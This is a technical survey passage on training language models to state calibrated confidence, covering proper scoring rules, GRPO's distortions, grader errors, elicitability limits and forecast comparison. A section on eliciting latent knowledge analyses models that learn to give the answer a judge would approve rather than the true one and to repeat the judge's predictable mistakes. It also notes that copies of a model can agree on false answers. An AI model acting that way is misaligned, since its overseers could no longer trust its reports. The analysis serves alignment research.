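The small model was much less accurate than GPT-5 but better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The comparison favors the small model because it was trained on mathematics problems with this reward, while GPT-5 was only prompted.

A confidence measure can also be well calibrated even if the model doesn't state it in its output. When the model was trained with PPO, the critic's predictions of the reward had a calibration error of only 0.06 on BeyondAIME.

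Wu and colleagues also asked the model for a confidence in each step of a solution. They combined these confidences into one number, by multiplying them or taking the lowest, and based the reward only on that number and the final answer. Neither method gives the model a reason to be honest about every step. Confidences of 0.5 and 0.8 in two steps have the same product as 0.8 and 0.5, so they earn the same reward. When they took the lowest confidence, the reward didn't depend on the others.

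Even so, training made the models more likely to give right steps higher confidence than wrong ones, which the reward alone did not require. When GPT-5 judged the steps, right steps had higher confidence in 62% of pairs before training, 79% after training on the lowest value, and 74% after training on the product.

### Several answers with probabilities

A single answer and its confidence leave out the rest of the model's belief. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. Honest confidence is optimal because each confidence affects only its own squared error, which is lowest on average when the confidence equals the answer's probability p of being right. Listing the three most likely answers is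 also optimal, since an answer given with honest confidence adds p − p(1 − p)/3 to the expected reward, and this rises with p.

On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, the new model's three answers included an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 when a model trained to give one answer responded three times. The new model also used about a third as many tokens, the units of text that models produce. But its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

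The table compares the calibration error of the first answer.

| Dataset | One answer | Three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Programming | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The HotpotQA result was worse because the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1. Any of the three answers was right in fewer than 30% of cases, so an honest total would usually have been well below 1. Lower totals would have received a higher reward, but training can reinforce only reports that the model produces. Puri and colleagues found that the model did not explore enough to stop making its confidences add up to 1.

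### How the optimizer can distort a correct reward

Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a variant of it. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The standard form then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

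The division can remove a strictly proper reward's incentive to report the true probability when the model forecasts a chance event, because all responses in a group share the same outcome. Suppose an event has probability 0.7, and half of the responses report 0.7 and half report 0.8. The table shows how much better 0.8 does than 0.7 under the logarithmic reward.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
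|---|---|---|---|
| Before the division | +0.134 | −0.405 | −0.028 |
| After the division | +2 | −2 | +0.8 |

Before the division, the large loss from reporting 0.8 when the event doesn't happen outweighs the smaller, more frequent gain when it does, so the honest report of 0.7 does better on average. The division makes the gain and the loss equal in size, so only their frequency matters. Because the event happens more often than not, training favors 0.8, and then even higher reports. As under the absolute error, the model has an incentive to report 1 if the event is more likely than not and 0 otherwise.

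The effect also occurs with more than two reports and with rewards other than the logarithmic one. When reports are close together, any smooth reward is almost a straight line in the report. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the line's steepness and keeps only whether it rises or falls. But a strictly proper reward works because the line is steeper for one outcome than for the other.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that, in a simulation with 20 types of event, standard GRPO drove every reported probability to 0.01 or 0.99, the ends of the allowed range. They then trained Qwen3-4B on the results of real experiments to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell.

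| Training method | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly changes because it depends only on whether a report is above or below 0.5, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. *AlphaBet* confirms the effect for a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which forecasts real events. With either the quadratic or the logarithmic reward, the division made the probabilities increasingly extreme and worsened both scores, while the share of events where the model's top choice was right stayed about the same.

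The division does much less harm with ordinary correctness rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with large groups, GRPO in effect maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. Both are highest when the model solves every problem, so the division only changes how much weight each problem gets. Improvement on a problem with a 1% success rate gets about five times as much weight as improvement on one with a 50% success rate. A method that is acceptable for training accuracy can therefore fail when developers reuse it to train confidence.

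GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can also distort rewards that depend on the other responses in the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a bonus for diverse answers. With four responses per question, the division changed the predicted final share of one answer from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695.

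In question answering, responses in a group may have different outcomes, since some can be right and others wrong. If every response gives the same answer, they all share an outcome, and the distortion can return. Tan and colleagues left out the division in their experiments.

Some models can be trained on a confidence reward without reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith et al., 2026) describes a classifier that outputs probabilities directly instead of writing them as text. If the right answers are known, developers can compute how a small change in each probability would change the score and adjust the model accordingly. This method has the same optimum as reinforcement learning but avoids the noise from sampling responses. A model that reasons in text before it states a confidence still has to learn from sampled responses.

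### Errors by the grader

A reward can elicit only the probability of the event that determines it. In these experiments, that event is the grader's approval of the answer, which is not quite the same as the answer being right. Suppose that a grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones. If an answer is right with probability 0.9, the grader accepts it with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.812,

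so the best report is 0.812.

Tan and colleagues list such errors as a limitation of their work. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact text match, which can reject a right answer because of its wording. Their calibration error is computed with the same grader, so it would not reveal these mistakes.

Random grading errors harm a model's answers less than its confidence reports. Suppose the grader rejects right answers at one fixed rate and approves wrong answers at another. If the two rates add up to less than 100%, the answer most likely to be right is also most likely to be approved. The model still has a reason to give its best answer, even though the confidence report that earns the most reward on average has changed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cites work in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even with incorrect reward signals. Such results don't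 show that confidence trained with the same grader would be accurate.

### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

Training rewards honest confidence only on the questions it uses, so the model has to generalize to others. The RLCR model's calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the six other datasets, and after training on mathematics it rose from 0.10 to 0.25. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that these errors are often high. On unfamiliar datasets, the model's confidences in competing answers often added up to more than 1, although only one answer could be right.

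Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on the factual questions of SimpleQA. Training reduced its calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45. They interpret this as evidence that calibration is a skill that carries over to new subjects. The model also ranked its answers better than before training, but it was right only 6% of the time. If it was overconfident throughout, an error of 0.46 means it claimed about 50% confidence on average. The critic did worse, with an error of 0.67, though it was the best-calibrated method on BeyondAIME.

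Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to improve transfer by asking the model for a second confidence, in the reasoning that led to its answer. They start from the RLCR reward. If the answer is right, they subtract 0.4 times the squared difference between the two confidences. If it is wrong, they subtract 0.15 times the square of the reasoning confidence. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on six unfamiliar datasets after training on mathematics.

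| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| RL-ARC, only the penalty for wrong answers | 47.1% | 0.15 |

The combined reward is not strictly proper. When an answer has a 0.5 probability of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence of 0.47 in the answer and 0.34 in the reasoning. The reward also does not elicit a belief about the reasoning, because the grader checks only the answer. With only the penalty for wrong answers, the best reasoning confidence is always 0, which leaves the RLCR reward. The theory therefore does not explain the lower calibration error in the last row, which must come from the course of training or from chance.

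A control experiment by Lee and Lee suggests that a change in the overall spread of confidence explains only a small part of the improvement. They shuffled the RL-ARC model's confidences among its answers, which kept the spread but destroyed any link between a confidence and its question. The calibration error on unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.16 to 0.19, close to RLCR's 0.20. Even so, the unshuffled confidences ranked right answers above wrong ones in only 54% of pairs, the same as RLCR. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC ranked 69% of pairs correctly, compared with 66% for RLCR, and its calibration error was 0.17, compared with 0.22.

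Researchers disagree about whether a separate model should supply the confidence. After training on mathematics, the best separate model that Damani and colleagues tried had a calibration error of 0.27 on unfamiliar datasets, slightly worse than RLCR's 0.25. In contrast, *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) finds that the advantage of its separately trained "companion" over confidence trained by reinforcement learning grows when the questions change from mathematics to facts. The companion transfers less well to models trained with RLCR, possibly because that training changes their internal representations more.

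*CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics, asking for their confidence both before and after they reason. It reports better calibration on science and trivia questions, but treats SimpleQA separately as a more extreme departure from the training subject.

Correcting the confidence after training doesn't avoid the problem either. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), corrections fitted on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, improved calibration on GSMHard, a harder set, but corrections fitted on GSMHard generally made calibration on GSM8K worse.

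## Beliefs about what the reward cannot observe

Sometimes the designer can observe only something related to what the question is about. For example, a regulator who wants to know what share of patients a drug helps may see only one patient's response. In *Elicitability*, Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023) determined exactly what a reward can elicit in such cases.

### What the data determine

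An analyst has a belief about an unknown quantity θ, submits a report in any format, and receives a reward that depends on the report and on data the designer collects. The distribution of the data depends on θ. The analyst's probability for each possible result is the average of that result's probabilities under the different values of θ, weighted by how strongly the analyst believes in each value. The theorem is that a reward can elicit a feature of the belief about θ exactly when this averaged distribution of the data determines the feature.

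The analyst's belief affects the expected reward of any report only through the averaged distribution. If two beliefs imply the same distribution, every report has the same expected reward under both, so no reward can make one report uniquely best under the first belief and a different report uniquely best under the second. Conversely, a strictly proper scoring rule for the data elicits the averaged distribution, from which anyone can compute whatever that distribution determines.

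This limit is stricter than the one on the variance of an observed outcome. A reward can elicit that variance if the model also reports the mean, but a longer report doesn't help when the reward cannot observe what the belief is about.

In the main example, a drug company knows more than the regulator about θ, the share of patients whom a new drug helps. The regulator tries the drug on one random patient and records x = 1 if it helps and x = 0 if not. The probability the company gives to x = 1 is the mean of its belief about θ, so a reward of 1 − (m − x)² for reporting m elicits that mean. No reward based on this trial can elicit anything more about the belief. The regulator learns almost nothing about θ from one patient, but the trial still gives the company a reason to report its mean honestly.

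With two patients, the probability that the drug helps both is the mean of θ². The reward −(m − x₁)² − (s − x₁x₂)² elicits the mean m and the mean square s, so s − m² is the variance of θ. With n patients, the regulator can elicit the means of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ, and anything they determine.

The mean and variance of a belief don't determine its median or mode. Suppose one company believes that θ is 0.6 with probability 0.8 and 0.1 with probability 0.2. Another believes that it is 0.4 with probability 0.8 and 0.9 with probability 0.2. The median and mode are 0.6 for the first company and 0.4 for the second, but both beliefs have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, so no reward based on two patients can distinguish them. A reward based on three patients could, but even four patients are not enough to distinguish the beliefs in the next table, which agree on the means of θ, θ², θ³ and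 θ⁴.

| Belief | Possible values of θ | Probabilities | Median and mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.4, 0.8 | 1/16, 10/16, 5/16 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2, 0.6, 1 | 5/16, 10/16, 1/16 | 0.6 |

Azrieli and colleagues conclude that no finite number of patients is enough to elicit the median or the mode. But if the belief has a sufficiently smooth density, the regulator can elicit an approximation to it with n patients, and the total squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

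How much of an analyst's belief can be recovered from their probabilities for the data also depends on how the data arise. Suppose an army numbers its tanks from 1 to θ, and the designer will see the number of one tank, with every tank equally likely. Let p(θ) be the analyst's probability that there are θ tanks. The analyst's probability that the designer sees number k is then the sum of p(θ)/θ over all θ ≥ k. Subtracting the probability for k + 1 leaves p(k)/k, and multiplying by k gives p(k). The analyst's probabilities for one tank number therefore determine their whole belief about how many tanks there are.

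Some kinds of noise make the data less useful for estimating θ without reducing what a reward can elicit. If the regulator's laboratory records the wrong result 10% of the time, the probability of a recorded success is 0.1 + 0.8m, which still determines the mean m. The incentive is weaker, because misstating m by d now lowers the expected reward by 0.64d² instead of d². The regulator can make up for this with a larger reward.

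### Ignorance and chance

A model may give heads a probability of 0.5 because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it has no information about the coin. The two cases differ in the model's *second-order belief*, which is its belief about what the probability of heads is. Researchers call uncertainty from chance *aleatoric* and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge *epistemic*. The table compares three second-order beliefs, where θ is now the coin's probability of heads.

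| Belief about the coin | Heads on one toss | Heads on both of two tosses | Variance of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.083 |
| It always lands the same way, but heads and tails are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The difference matters to anyone who could gather more evidence. A single toss would resolve all of the last-row model's uncertainty about the coin but teach the first-row model nothing about it. But if the reward depends on one toss, all three models have the same expected reward for every report, so the reward gives them no reason to answer differently from one another. This remains true if the designer asks about ignorance directly or requests an essay about the coin.

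A reward based on two tosses can separate the three beliefs, because they imply different probabilities of two heads. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* reports that Frongillo and others had earlier used two tosses to elicit an agent's confidence in its estimate of a coin's bias. Azrieli and colleagues prove more generally that if different values of θ always lead to different distributions of the data, two independent observations are enough to elicit whether the analyst is certain of θ and, if so, of which value.

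### Second-order predictions from single outcomes

Developers would like a neural network to output its second-order belief, because the spread of that belief would show how much the network doesn't know. But most training data contain only one outcome for each input. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss on single outcomes makes an honest second-order report the single best one, as strictly proper scoring rules do for ordinary probabilities. They concluded that no such loss seems to exist for either categorical or numerical outcomes. The coin example confirms this, since different second-order beliefs can imply the same probabilities for a single outcome.

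The result undermines the usual justification for *evidential deep learning*, a family of methods that train networks to output second-order distributions by minimizing a loss on single outcomes. For classification, the network outputs a distribution Q over the probability of an event. The loss is often an ordinary loss averaged over Q, plus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and the uniform distribution, which penalizes the network for being too certain.

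With squared error as the ordinary loss, we can work out what such a network learns. Let m and v be the mean and variance of Q, and let q be the probability of the event given everything the network knows. The expected value of the first part is

(m − q)² + v + q(1 − q).

This is lowest at m = q and v = 0. Without the penalty, the network should therefore report q as the exact probability, even if it has no information about which way the coin always lands. With the penalty, if the network can output any distribution, the best Q is a bell curve around q, cut off at 0 and 1. Its variance is about λ/2 unless q is close to 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is 0.1 for λ = 0.02 and 0.05 for λ = 0.005. The developer's choice of λ sets this width, regardless of how uncertain the network is.

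A network trained this way might still give wider distributions on unfamiliar inputs, but its loss doesn't guarantee that. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, ran a simulation in which evidential deep learning reported high uncertainty in a region where its predictions were accurate. An ensemble, which measures uncertainty by the disagreement among separately trained networks, reported low uncertainty in a region where all its networks fitted the data badly.

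Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that nobody can observe a probability. The loss would need to compare the model's distribution over probabilities with an observed probability, but it can only compare that distribution with an outcome. They infer that learning such a distribution requires a prior, meaning a belief about the probabilities that the developer supplies before training. That prior then influences the model's stated uncertainty.

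### Learning from repeated outcomes

Bengs and colleagues' argument is about losses that use one outcome at a time. Repeated outcomes provide some of the missing information without anyone having to observe a probability.

In one simple case, the model reports the probability r that two outcomes will be the same and receives a reward of −(r − z)², where z is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the model considers the outcomes independent, its best report is the sum of the squared probabilities. For the repair, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, this is 0.34. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* points out that this makes the report much shorter when there are many possible outcomes, because eliciting the same sum with a single outcome requires the model to report the whole distribution.

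A model that is unsure of the probabilities doesn't consider the outcomes independent, since the first is evidence about the second. It should report a match probability of 0.5 for the fair coin and 1 for the coin that always lands the same way. The reward still elicits honest reports about matches, but a high report can mean either that the model considers one outcome very likely or that it is unsure which outcome will keep recurring. To distinguish these cases, the designer also has to elicit the probabilities for a single outcome.

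Even with extra outcomes, a reward can't elicit every feature as a single number. For example, *Multi-Observation Elicitation* shows that no reward based on two independent outcomes elicits the fourth central moment this way. It also mentions repeated scientific experiments and engineering tests as natural sources of independent outcomes. *Multi-Observation Regression* (2018) considers how to train models on losses that use several independent outcomes for each input. When each input has only one outcome, developers can substitute the outcomes of similar inputs.

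Johnson and colleagues apply the idea to generative models by training a model to predict pairs of answers that two people gave independently to the same question. The model predicts the first answer, then sees it and predicts the second. A model that has already learned how likely people are to give each answer doesn't change its prediction after seeing one, so the size of the change measures the model's ignorance of those probabilities. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student who copies from a neighbor only when unsure of the answer.

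Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y at first, and p(y | y) the probability it gives to y after seeing someone else answer y. The measure of ignorance is

p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)].

For a fair coin, seeing heads leaves the probability of heads at 0.5, so the measure is 0. For a coin that always lands the same way, seeing heads raises the probability to 1, so the measure is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In both cases the measure equals the variance of θ from the table.

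Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, its probability for an answer equals the average of the true probabilities across all the questions it treats alike, and its measure of ignorance equals their variance. This result requires no assumption about the shape of the true probabilities. The ordinary logarithmic loss is strictly proper for predictions of pairs, so developers can use standard training methods.

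One of their examples is the request "Tell me about digit 5641 of π". The model might give the reply "That is 7" a probability of only 0.02, either because it doesn't know the digit or because people could reply in many other ways. Suppose experts name the digit in these words 20% of the time, and the model considers all ten digits equally likely. After seeing one expert reply "That is 7", it raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.2. If it already knew that the digit was 7 and that experts rarely phrase the answer this way, the probability would stay at 0.02.

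Dividing the first probability by the second gives a lower bound on the chance that experts would ever give the reply. This bound is 0.1 for the model that doesn't know the digit and 1 for the model that does. In Johnson and colleagues' experiments on images that people label differently, models trained on pairs estimated their own ignorance better than existing methods did. In their artificial language and navigation tasks, comparing these two probabilities reliably detected false statements and unsafe actions.

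### What counts as a second outcome

A coin can be tossed twice, but many questions have no obvious second outcome. For example, looking up the same digit of π again will always give the same result. The probability that the digit is 7 is therefore either 0 or 1, and if the model's confidence that it is 7 is m, the variance of that probability must be m(1 − m). A second lookup adds nothing and isn't needed, because all of the model's uncertainty about a settled fact is ignorance, which its ordinary confidence already measures fully.

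Johnson and colleagues suggest asking two human experts the same question. This supplies a second outcome, but the outcome is now an expert's answer. If every expert holds the same misconception, a model that knows this can predict both answers perfectly. The measure of ignorance is then zero, even if the model doesn't know the truth.

When an event happens only once, the designer has to choose a similar event to pair with it. For example, the designer could pair a machine's next repair with the repair of another machine that has the same fault. That choice determines what counts as ignorance. Suppose the repair cost depends on whether a factory received a bad batch of parts, and the model doesn't know which factories did. If both machines in each pair come from the same factory, their costs tend to be high or low together, and the model's uncertainty about the batch counts as ignorance.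 If they come from different factories with unrelated supplies, that uncertainty counts as chance.

The designer can sometimes get the information a second-order belief would provide without observing a second outcome. If an inspection will take place before the repair, the designer can ask for the probability of each inspection result and the probability of an expensive repair given each result. The logarithmic reward elicits these answers because the designer will observe both the inspection result and the cost. A model might report that the current probability of an expensive repair is 0.3 and that the inspection is equally likely to change it to 0.1 or 0.5. The designer can use these answers to work out how much the inspection is worth, which is often why people want to know whether uncertainty comes from ignorance.

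### Sets of probabilities

In the cases so far, even a model that is unsure of a coin's bias has a single probability for heads, which it gets by averaging over the possible biases. Some statisticians and philosophers think a forecaster with little evidence should instead hold a set of probabilities, called an *imprecise* belief. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%.

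Such a forecaster has no single expected reward to maximize. Under the quadratic reward, reporting 0.5 is best if the chance is 50%, and reporting 0.7 is best if it is 70%, so the forecaster can't say which report is better. According to Singh and colleagues, this kind of indecision underlies several earlier proofs that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise beliefs.

A forecaster can resolve the indecision by choosing the report with the lowest expected loss in the worst case. Bailie and Derr (2025), in *Property Elicitation on Imprecise Probabilities*, study which features a reward elicits under this rule. If the forecaster's set contains all probabilities from 0 to 0.5 and the loss is squared error, the worst case for a report r below 0.5 is a probability of 0.5, with an expected loss of (r − 0.5)² + 0.25. For a report above 0.5, the worst case is a probability of 0, with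 an expected loss of r². The best report is therefore 0.5.

In general, Bailie and Derr find that the forecaster reports the feature for whichever member of the set has the highest Bayes risk. For squared error on a yes-or-no event, this is the probability closest to one half. A forecaster whose set runs from 0.5 to 0.7 and one who is sure that the chance is 0.5 therefore both report 0.5, so we can't infer the width of the set from the report.

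Bailie and Derr also give conditions that a feature must meet to be elicitable in this way. It must be elicitable for single distributions, so the variance still cannot be elicited. If two sets of distributions have the same value of the feature, their mixtures and their union must have that value too. It is an open question whether these conditions are enough.

These results apply to models trained to do well on the worst of several populations. Suppose machines fail 10% of the time in one factory and 40% of the time in another, and the model can't tell which factory a machine comes from. Training the model to minimize the larger of the two factories' average squared errors teaches it to report a 40% chance of failure. Ordinary training on equal numbers of machines from each factory teaches it to report 25%.

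Singh and colleagues propose a way to elicit the whole set. The person who will use the forecast has several rules for turning a set into a decision, such as averaging its members or preparing for the worst one. This person tells the forecaster how likely each rule is to be used. After the forecaster reports, a random draw selects a rule, and a reward scores the forecast that the rule produces. For example, if the set is an interval, the draw might select its lower end half of the time and its upper end the other half. If the forecaster judges its own prospects by the same rule, it does best to report both ends honestly.

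Training on average reward would teach a model to report a single probability, however little it knows. If it rains on 60% of a set of days the model can't tell apart, the average quadratic reward is highest when both ends of the interval it reports are 0.6.

### When a judge decides the reward

Trainers often can't check whether an answer is true, so they base the reward on the verdict of a judge, either a person or another model. The verdict is then the only data, and by the theorem of Azrieli and colleagues, a reward can elicit only those features of the model's beliefs that its prediction of the verdict determines.

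Suppose a model has written a program and believes that it is free of bugs with probability 0.1. The reviewer approves every program that has no bugs but also overlooks bugs 90% of the time. The model should therefore expect approval with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91.

As with the grader errors in training, a quadratic reward also elicits this confidence, even though the model thinks the program is probably faulty.

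The designer can correct for the reviewer's mistakes in simple cases. Suppose the reviewer has the same 0.9 chance of overlooking any bug, and both the designer and the model know this. Then a 0.91 probability of approval implies that the program has no bugs with probability (0.91 − 0.9)/0.1 = 0.1. But the model has only a weak incentive to report this probability accurately, because misstating it by d changes the implied probability of approval by only 0.1d, which lowers the expected reward by 0.01d².

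The correction fails if the model can tell which bugs the reviewer will overlook. A model that is sure its program has no bugs expects approval, and so does a model that is sure its program has a bug this reviewer never notices. Both predict the verdict with certainty, so no reward based on the verdict can give them a reason to answer differently.

If checking answers is possible but takes a lot of work, the designer can thoroughly check a random 5% of them and give rewards only for those. Honest reports are still optimal as long as the checks are accurate and the model can't predict which answers will be checked. This does not help with questions whose answers nobody can check.

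For beliefs about what the reward cannot observe, the designer can compare answers from several reporters. Frongillo and Waggoner describe a large literature on this approach, known as *peer prediction*. A reporter whose reward depends on the others' answers has an incentive to predict those answers, so the designs try to make honesty each reporter's best strategy when the others are honest. Some designs need only three reporters who each answer one question. Copies of the same model are poorly suited to this, because they tend to make the same mistakes and can also agree on a false answer.

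### Honest answers where nobody can check

If the judge makes no mistakes on the training questions, the reward elicits honest answers to them. But developers also want honest answers to harder questions, which the judge would get wrong. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this problem in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee a solution.

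They call an answer honest if it is the one the model considers most likely to be true. An *evaluation simulator* is a model that instead gives the answer the judge would consider most likely. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The reward is 1 if the answer matches the judge's best guess and 0 otherwise.
- The judge makes no mistakes under the training conditions but makes some under other conditions.
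- The training method has no preference among models that earn the highest possible expected reward under all the training conditions.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. In the paper's example, a model learns to say whether programs are correct, and a human engineer has labeled all the training programs accurately. An honest model, which reports whether the program is correct, and an evaluation simulator, which predicts the engineer's label, give the same answers throughout training and earn the same rewards. Their answers differ only on programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

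A companion theorem covers judges who already make mistakes during training. If a model can learn to predict these mistakes, an honest model earns less reward than one that repeats them, so every model that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. For example, if the engineer approves any program with tidy comments, being honest about a faulty program with tidy comments lowers the reward. Unpredictable mistakes, like random grading errors, need not have this effect.

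The theorems also assume, for simplicity, that the model and its developers describe the world using the same variables, that the model is never wrong about what it directly observes, and that every question asks for the value of one variable. These assumptions make the developers' task easier, so they don't weaken the impossibility result. The companion theorem further assumes that answers affect nothing except the reward and that the best way to answer changes when conditions change.

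The theorem depends most on the third assumption in the list. A training method with no preference between two models may produce either one, but real training methods favor some models over others, depending on the network's design, its starting point and the order of the data. They might favor honest models or simulators, and the theorem doesn't show which is more likely. It also doesn't cover training methods that use more than a model's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal computations, to provide feedback during training.

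The impossibility results in elicitability theory concern the best report on a question for which the model is rewarded, whereas the theorem of Friedl and colleagues concerns how a model answers questions for which it receives no reward. A better scoring rule would not solve this problem. If the judge makes no mistakes in training, the probability that an answer is right equals the probability that the judge approves it. A model that has learned to report one of these probabilities therefore earns the same reward as a model that has learned to report the other, even under a strictly proper scoring rule.

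Friedl and colleagues also note that the honest answer, as they define it, is the mode of the model's belief, and they cite Heinrich's proof that the mode is not elicitable. But that proof concerns continuous outcomes, and their formal model uses discrete variables, for which the exact-match reward does elicit the mode. The difficulty they identify comes entirely from the questions the judge gets wrong.

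### Forecasts that affect what happens

The theory also assumes that a report doesn't change the outcome. Suppose that announcing a probability r of a bank run makes the actual probability exactly r. Every forecast is then accurate, but the expected quadratic reward is −r(1 − r), which is highest at 0 and 1, so the forecaster gains by making the outcome predictable. Forecasts about alternative actions raise a related problem. If a company replaces a machine, the designer never sees what a repair would have cost. When forecasts influence the choice, a model may favor the action whose result it can predict best. The designer can remove this incentive by choosing at random, with a known positive probability for every action, and dividing the reward for the chosen action's forecast by that action's probability. In other cases the model itself makes the choice, as when it picks an answer and then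 states its confidence. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) characterizes the questions that a designer can reward in such cases without distorting the choice, if the report is a single number. For a test of several multiple-choice questions that rewards each right answer, the designer can ask for the expected score, but asking for the probability that the score exceeds a fixed cutoff always distorts either the answers or the report.

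## Checking and comparing reports after the outcome

Evaluators also use rewards and losses to compare forecasters. They average each forecaster's rewards or losses over many past questions and rank the forecasters by this average, or *score*. A score reliably ranks the true value of a feature above false ones only if it elicits that feature.

Suppose a repair costs 1, 3 or 10 thousand dollars with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and two models must report its mean cost. One reports the true mean, 4.3, and the other reports 2.

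| Report | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 (correct) | 14.61 | 3.42 |
| 2 | 19.90 | 3.10 |

The absolute error ranks the wrong report first because it elicits the median, which is 3. Collecting more data only makes it more certain that the worse forecaster will win.

If no reward elicits a feature by itself, every score for that feature alone fails in this way, or at best ties, under some belief. Regulators who want to compare banks' figures for expected shortfall therefore need to score them together with a quantile.

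### When valid scores disagree

Many scores elicit the same feature. They all rank a perfect forecaster first, but they can rank imperfect ones differently. In *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, Patton (2019) proves that all losses that elicit the mean will rank two forecasters in the same order if one forecaster has all the information the other has, both use models of the right form, and neither model contains estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, the order can depend on the loss.

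The agreement follows from the form of Bregman losses. If a forecaster always reports the correct mean given what it knows, its expected loss is the average of φ(outcome) minus the average of φ(report), where φ is the convex function behind the loss. The less informed forecaster's report is an average of the reports that the better-informed one would give in the same situations. Because φ is convex, this averaging lowers the average of φ(report), so the better-informed forecaster has the lower expected loss for every convex φ.

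This argument no longer applies when each forecaster has information the other lacks. In the earlier example, 30% of repairs cost 10. Model A is given the inspection results and reports a 0.1 chance of an expensive repair for half the machines and 0.5 for the rest. Model B is given the service records instead, which rule out an expensive repair for a quarter of the machines and leave a 0.4 chance for the rest. Both models report their probabilities honestly and are perfectly calibrated.

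| Model | Average quadratic reward | Average logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|
| A (inspection) | −0.170 | −0.509 |
| B (service records) | −0.180 | −0.505 |

A scores higher under the quadratic reward, but B scores higher under the logarithmic one. To see why, suppose the owner of a machine takes a precaution whenever the reported probability exceeds some threshold. Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting each forecaster's average loss at every threshold, which they call a *Murphy diagram*. One forecaster does at least as well as another under every valid score exactly when its curve is never higher. Here the curves cross, because B's reports lead to better decisions at thresholds below 0.2 and A's do at thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5. The logarithmic reward gives more weight than the quadratic reward to thresholds below 0.2.

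The designer of a benchmark should therefore choose a score that suits the decisions people will base on the forecasts. If missing an expensive repair does nine times as much harm as taking a needless precaution, the relevant threshold is 0.1 and B is the better model. Gneiting advised either announcing the score beforehand or naming the feature and using any score that elicits it. Patton argues that only the first option is safe in practice, because real forecasters have imperfect models and different information. He compared forecasts of US inflation by the Federal Reserve's staff, professional forecasters and consumers. The staff came first on squared error and the professionals second, but the ranking changed under other losses that also elicit the mean and penalize errors in one direction more heavily.

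The choice of score also matters when developers train models. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, using five strictly proper rewards, and tested it on 965 others. The table shows two of the trained models and the untrained one. The last row gives the test results for a constant forecast of 27%, the share of training questions with the answer "yes".

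| Forecaster | Squared error | Logarithmic reward | Calibration error | "Yes" ranked above "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the quadratic reward | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 75% of pairs |
| Trained on the logarithmic reward | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 74% of pairs |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 72% of pairs |
| Constant 27% | 0.2040 | −0.598 | 0.015 | 50% of pairs |

Each trained model does better than the other on the score it was trained for. But the differences are small, and when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, the differences in overall performance depended on the seed. Both trained models clearly beat the untrained one on either score, so the choice of score matters here only when comparing the two trained models.

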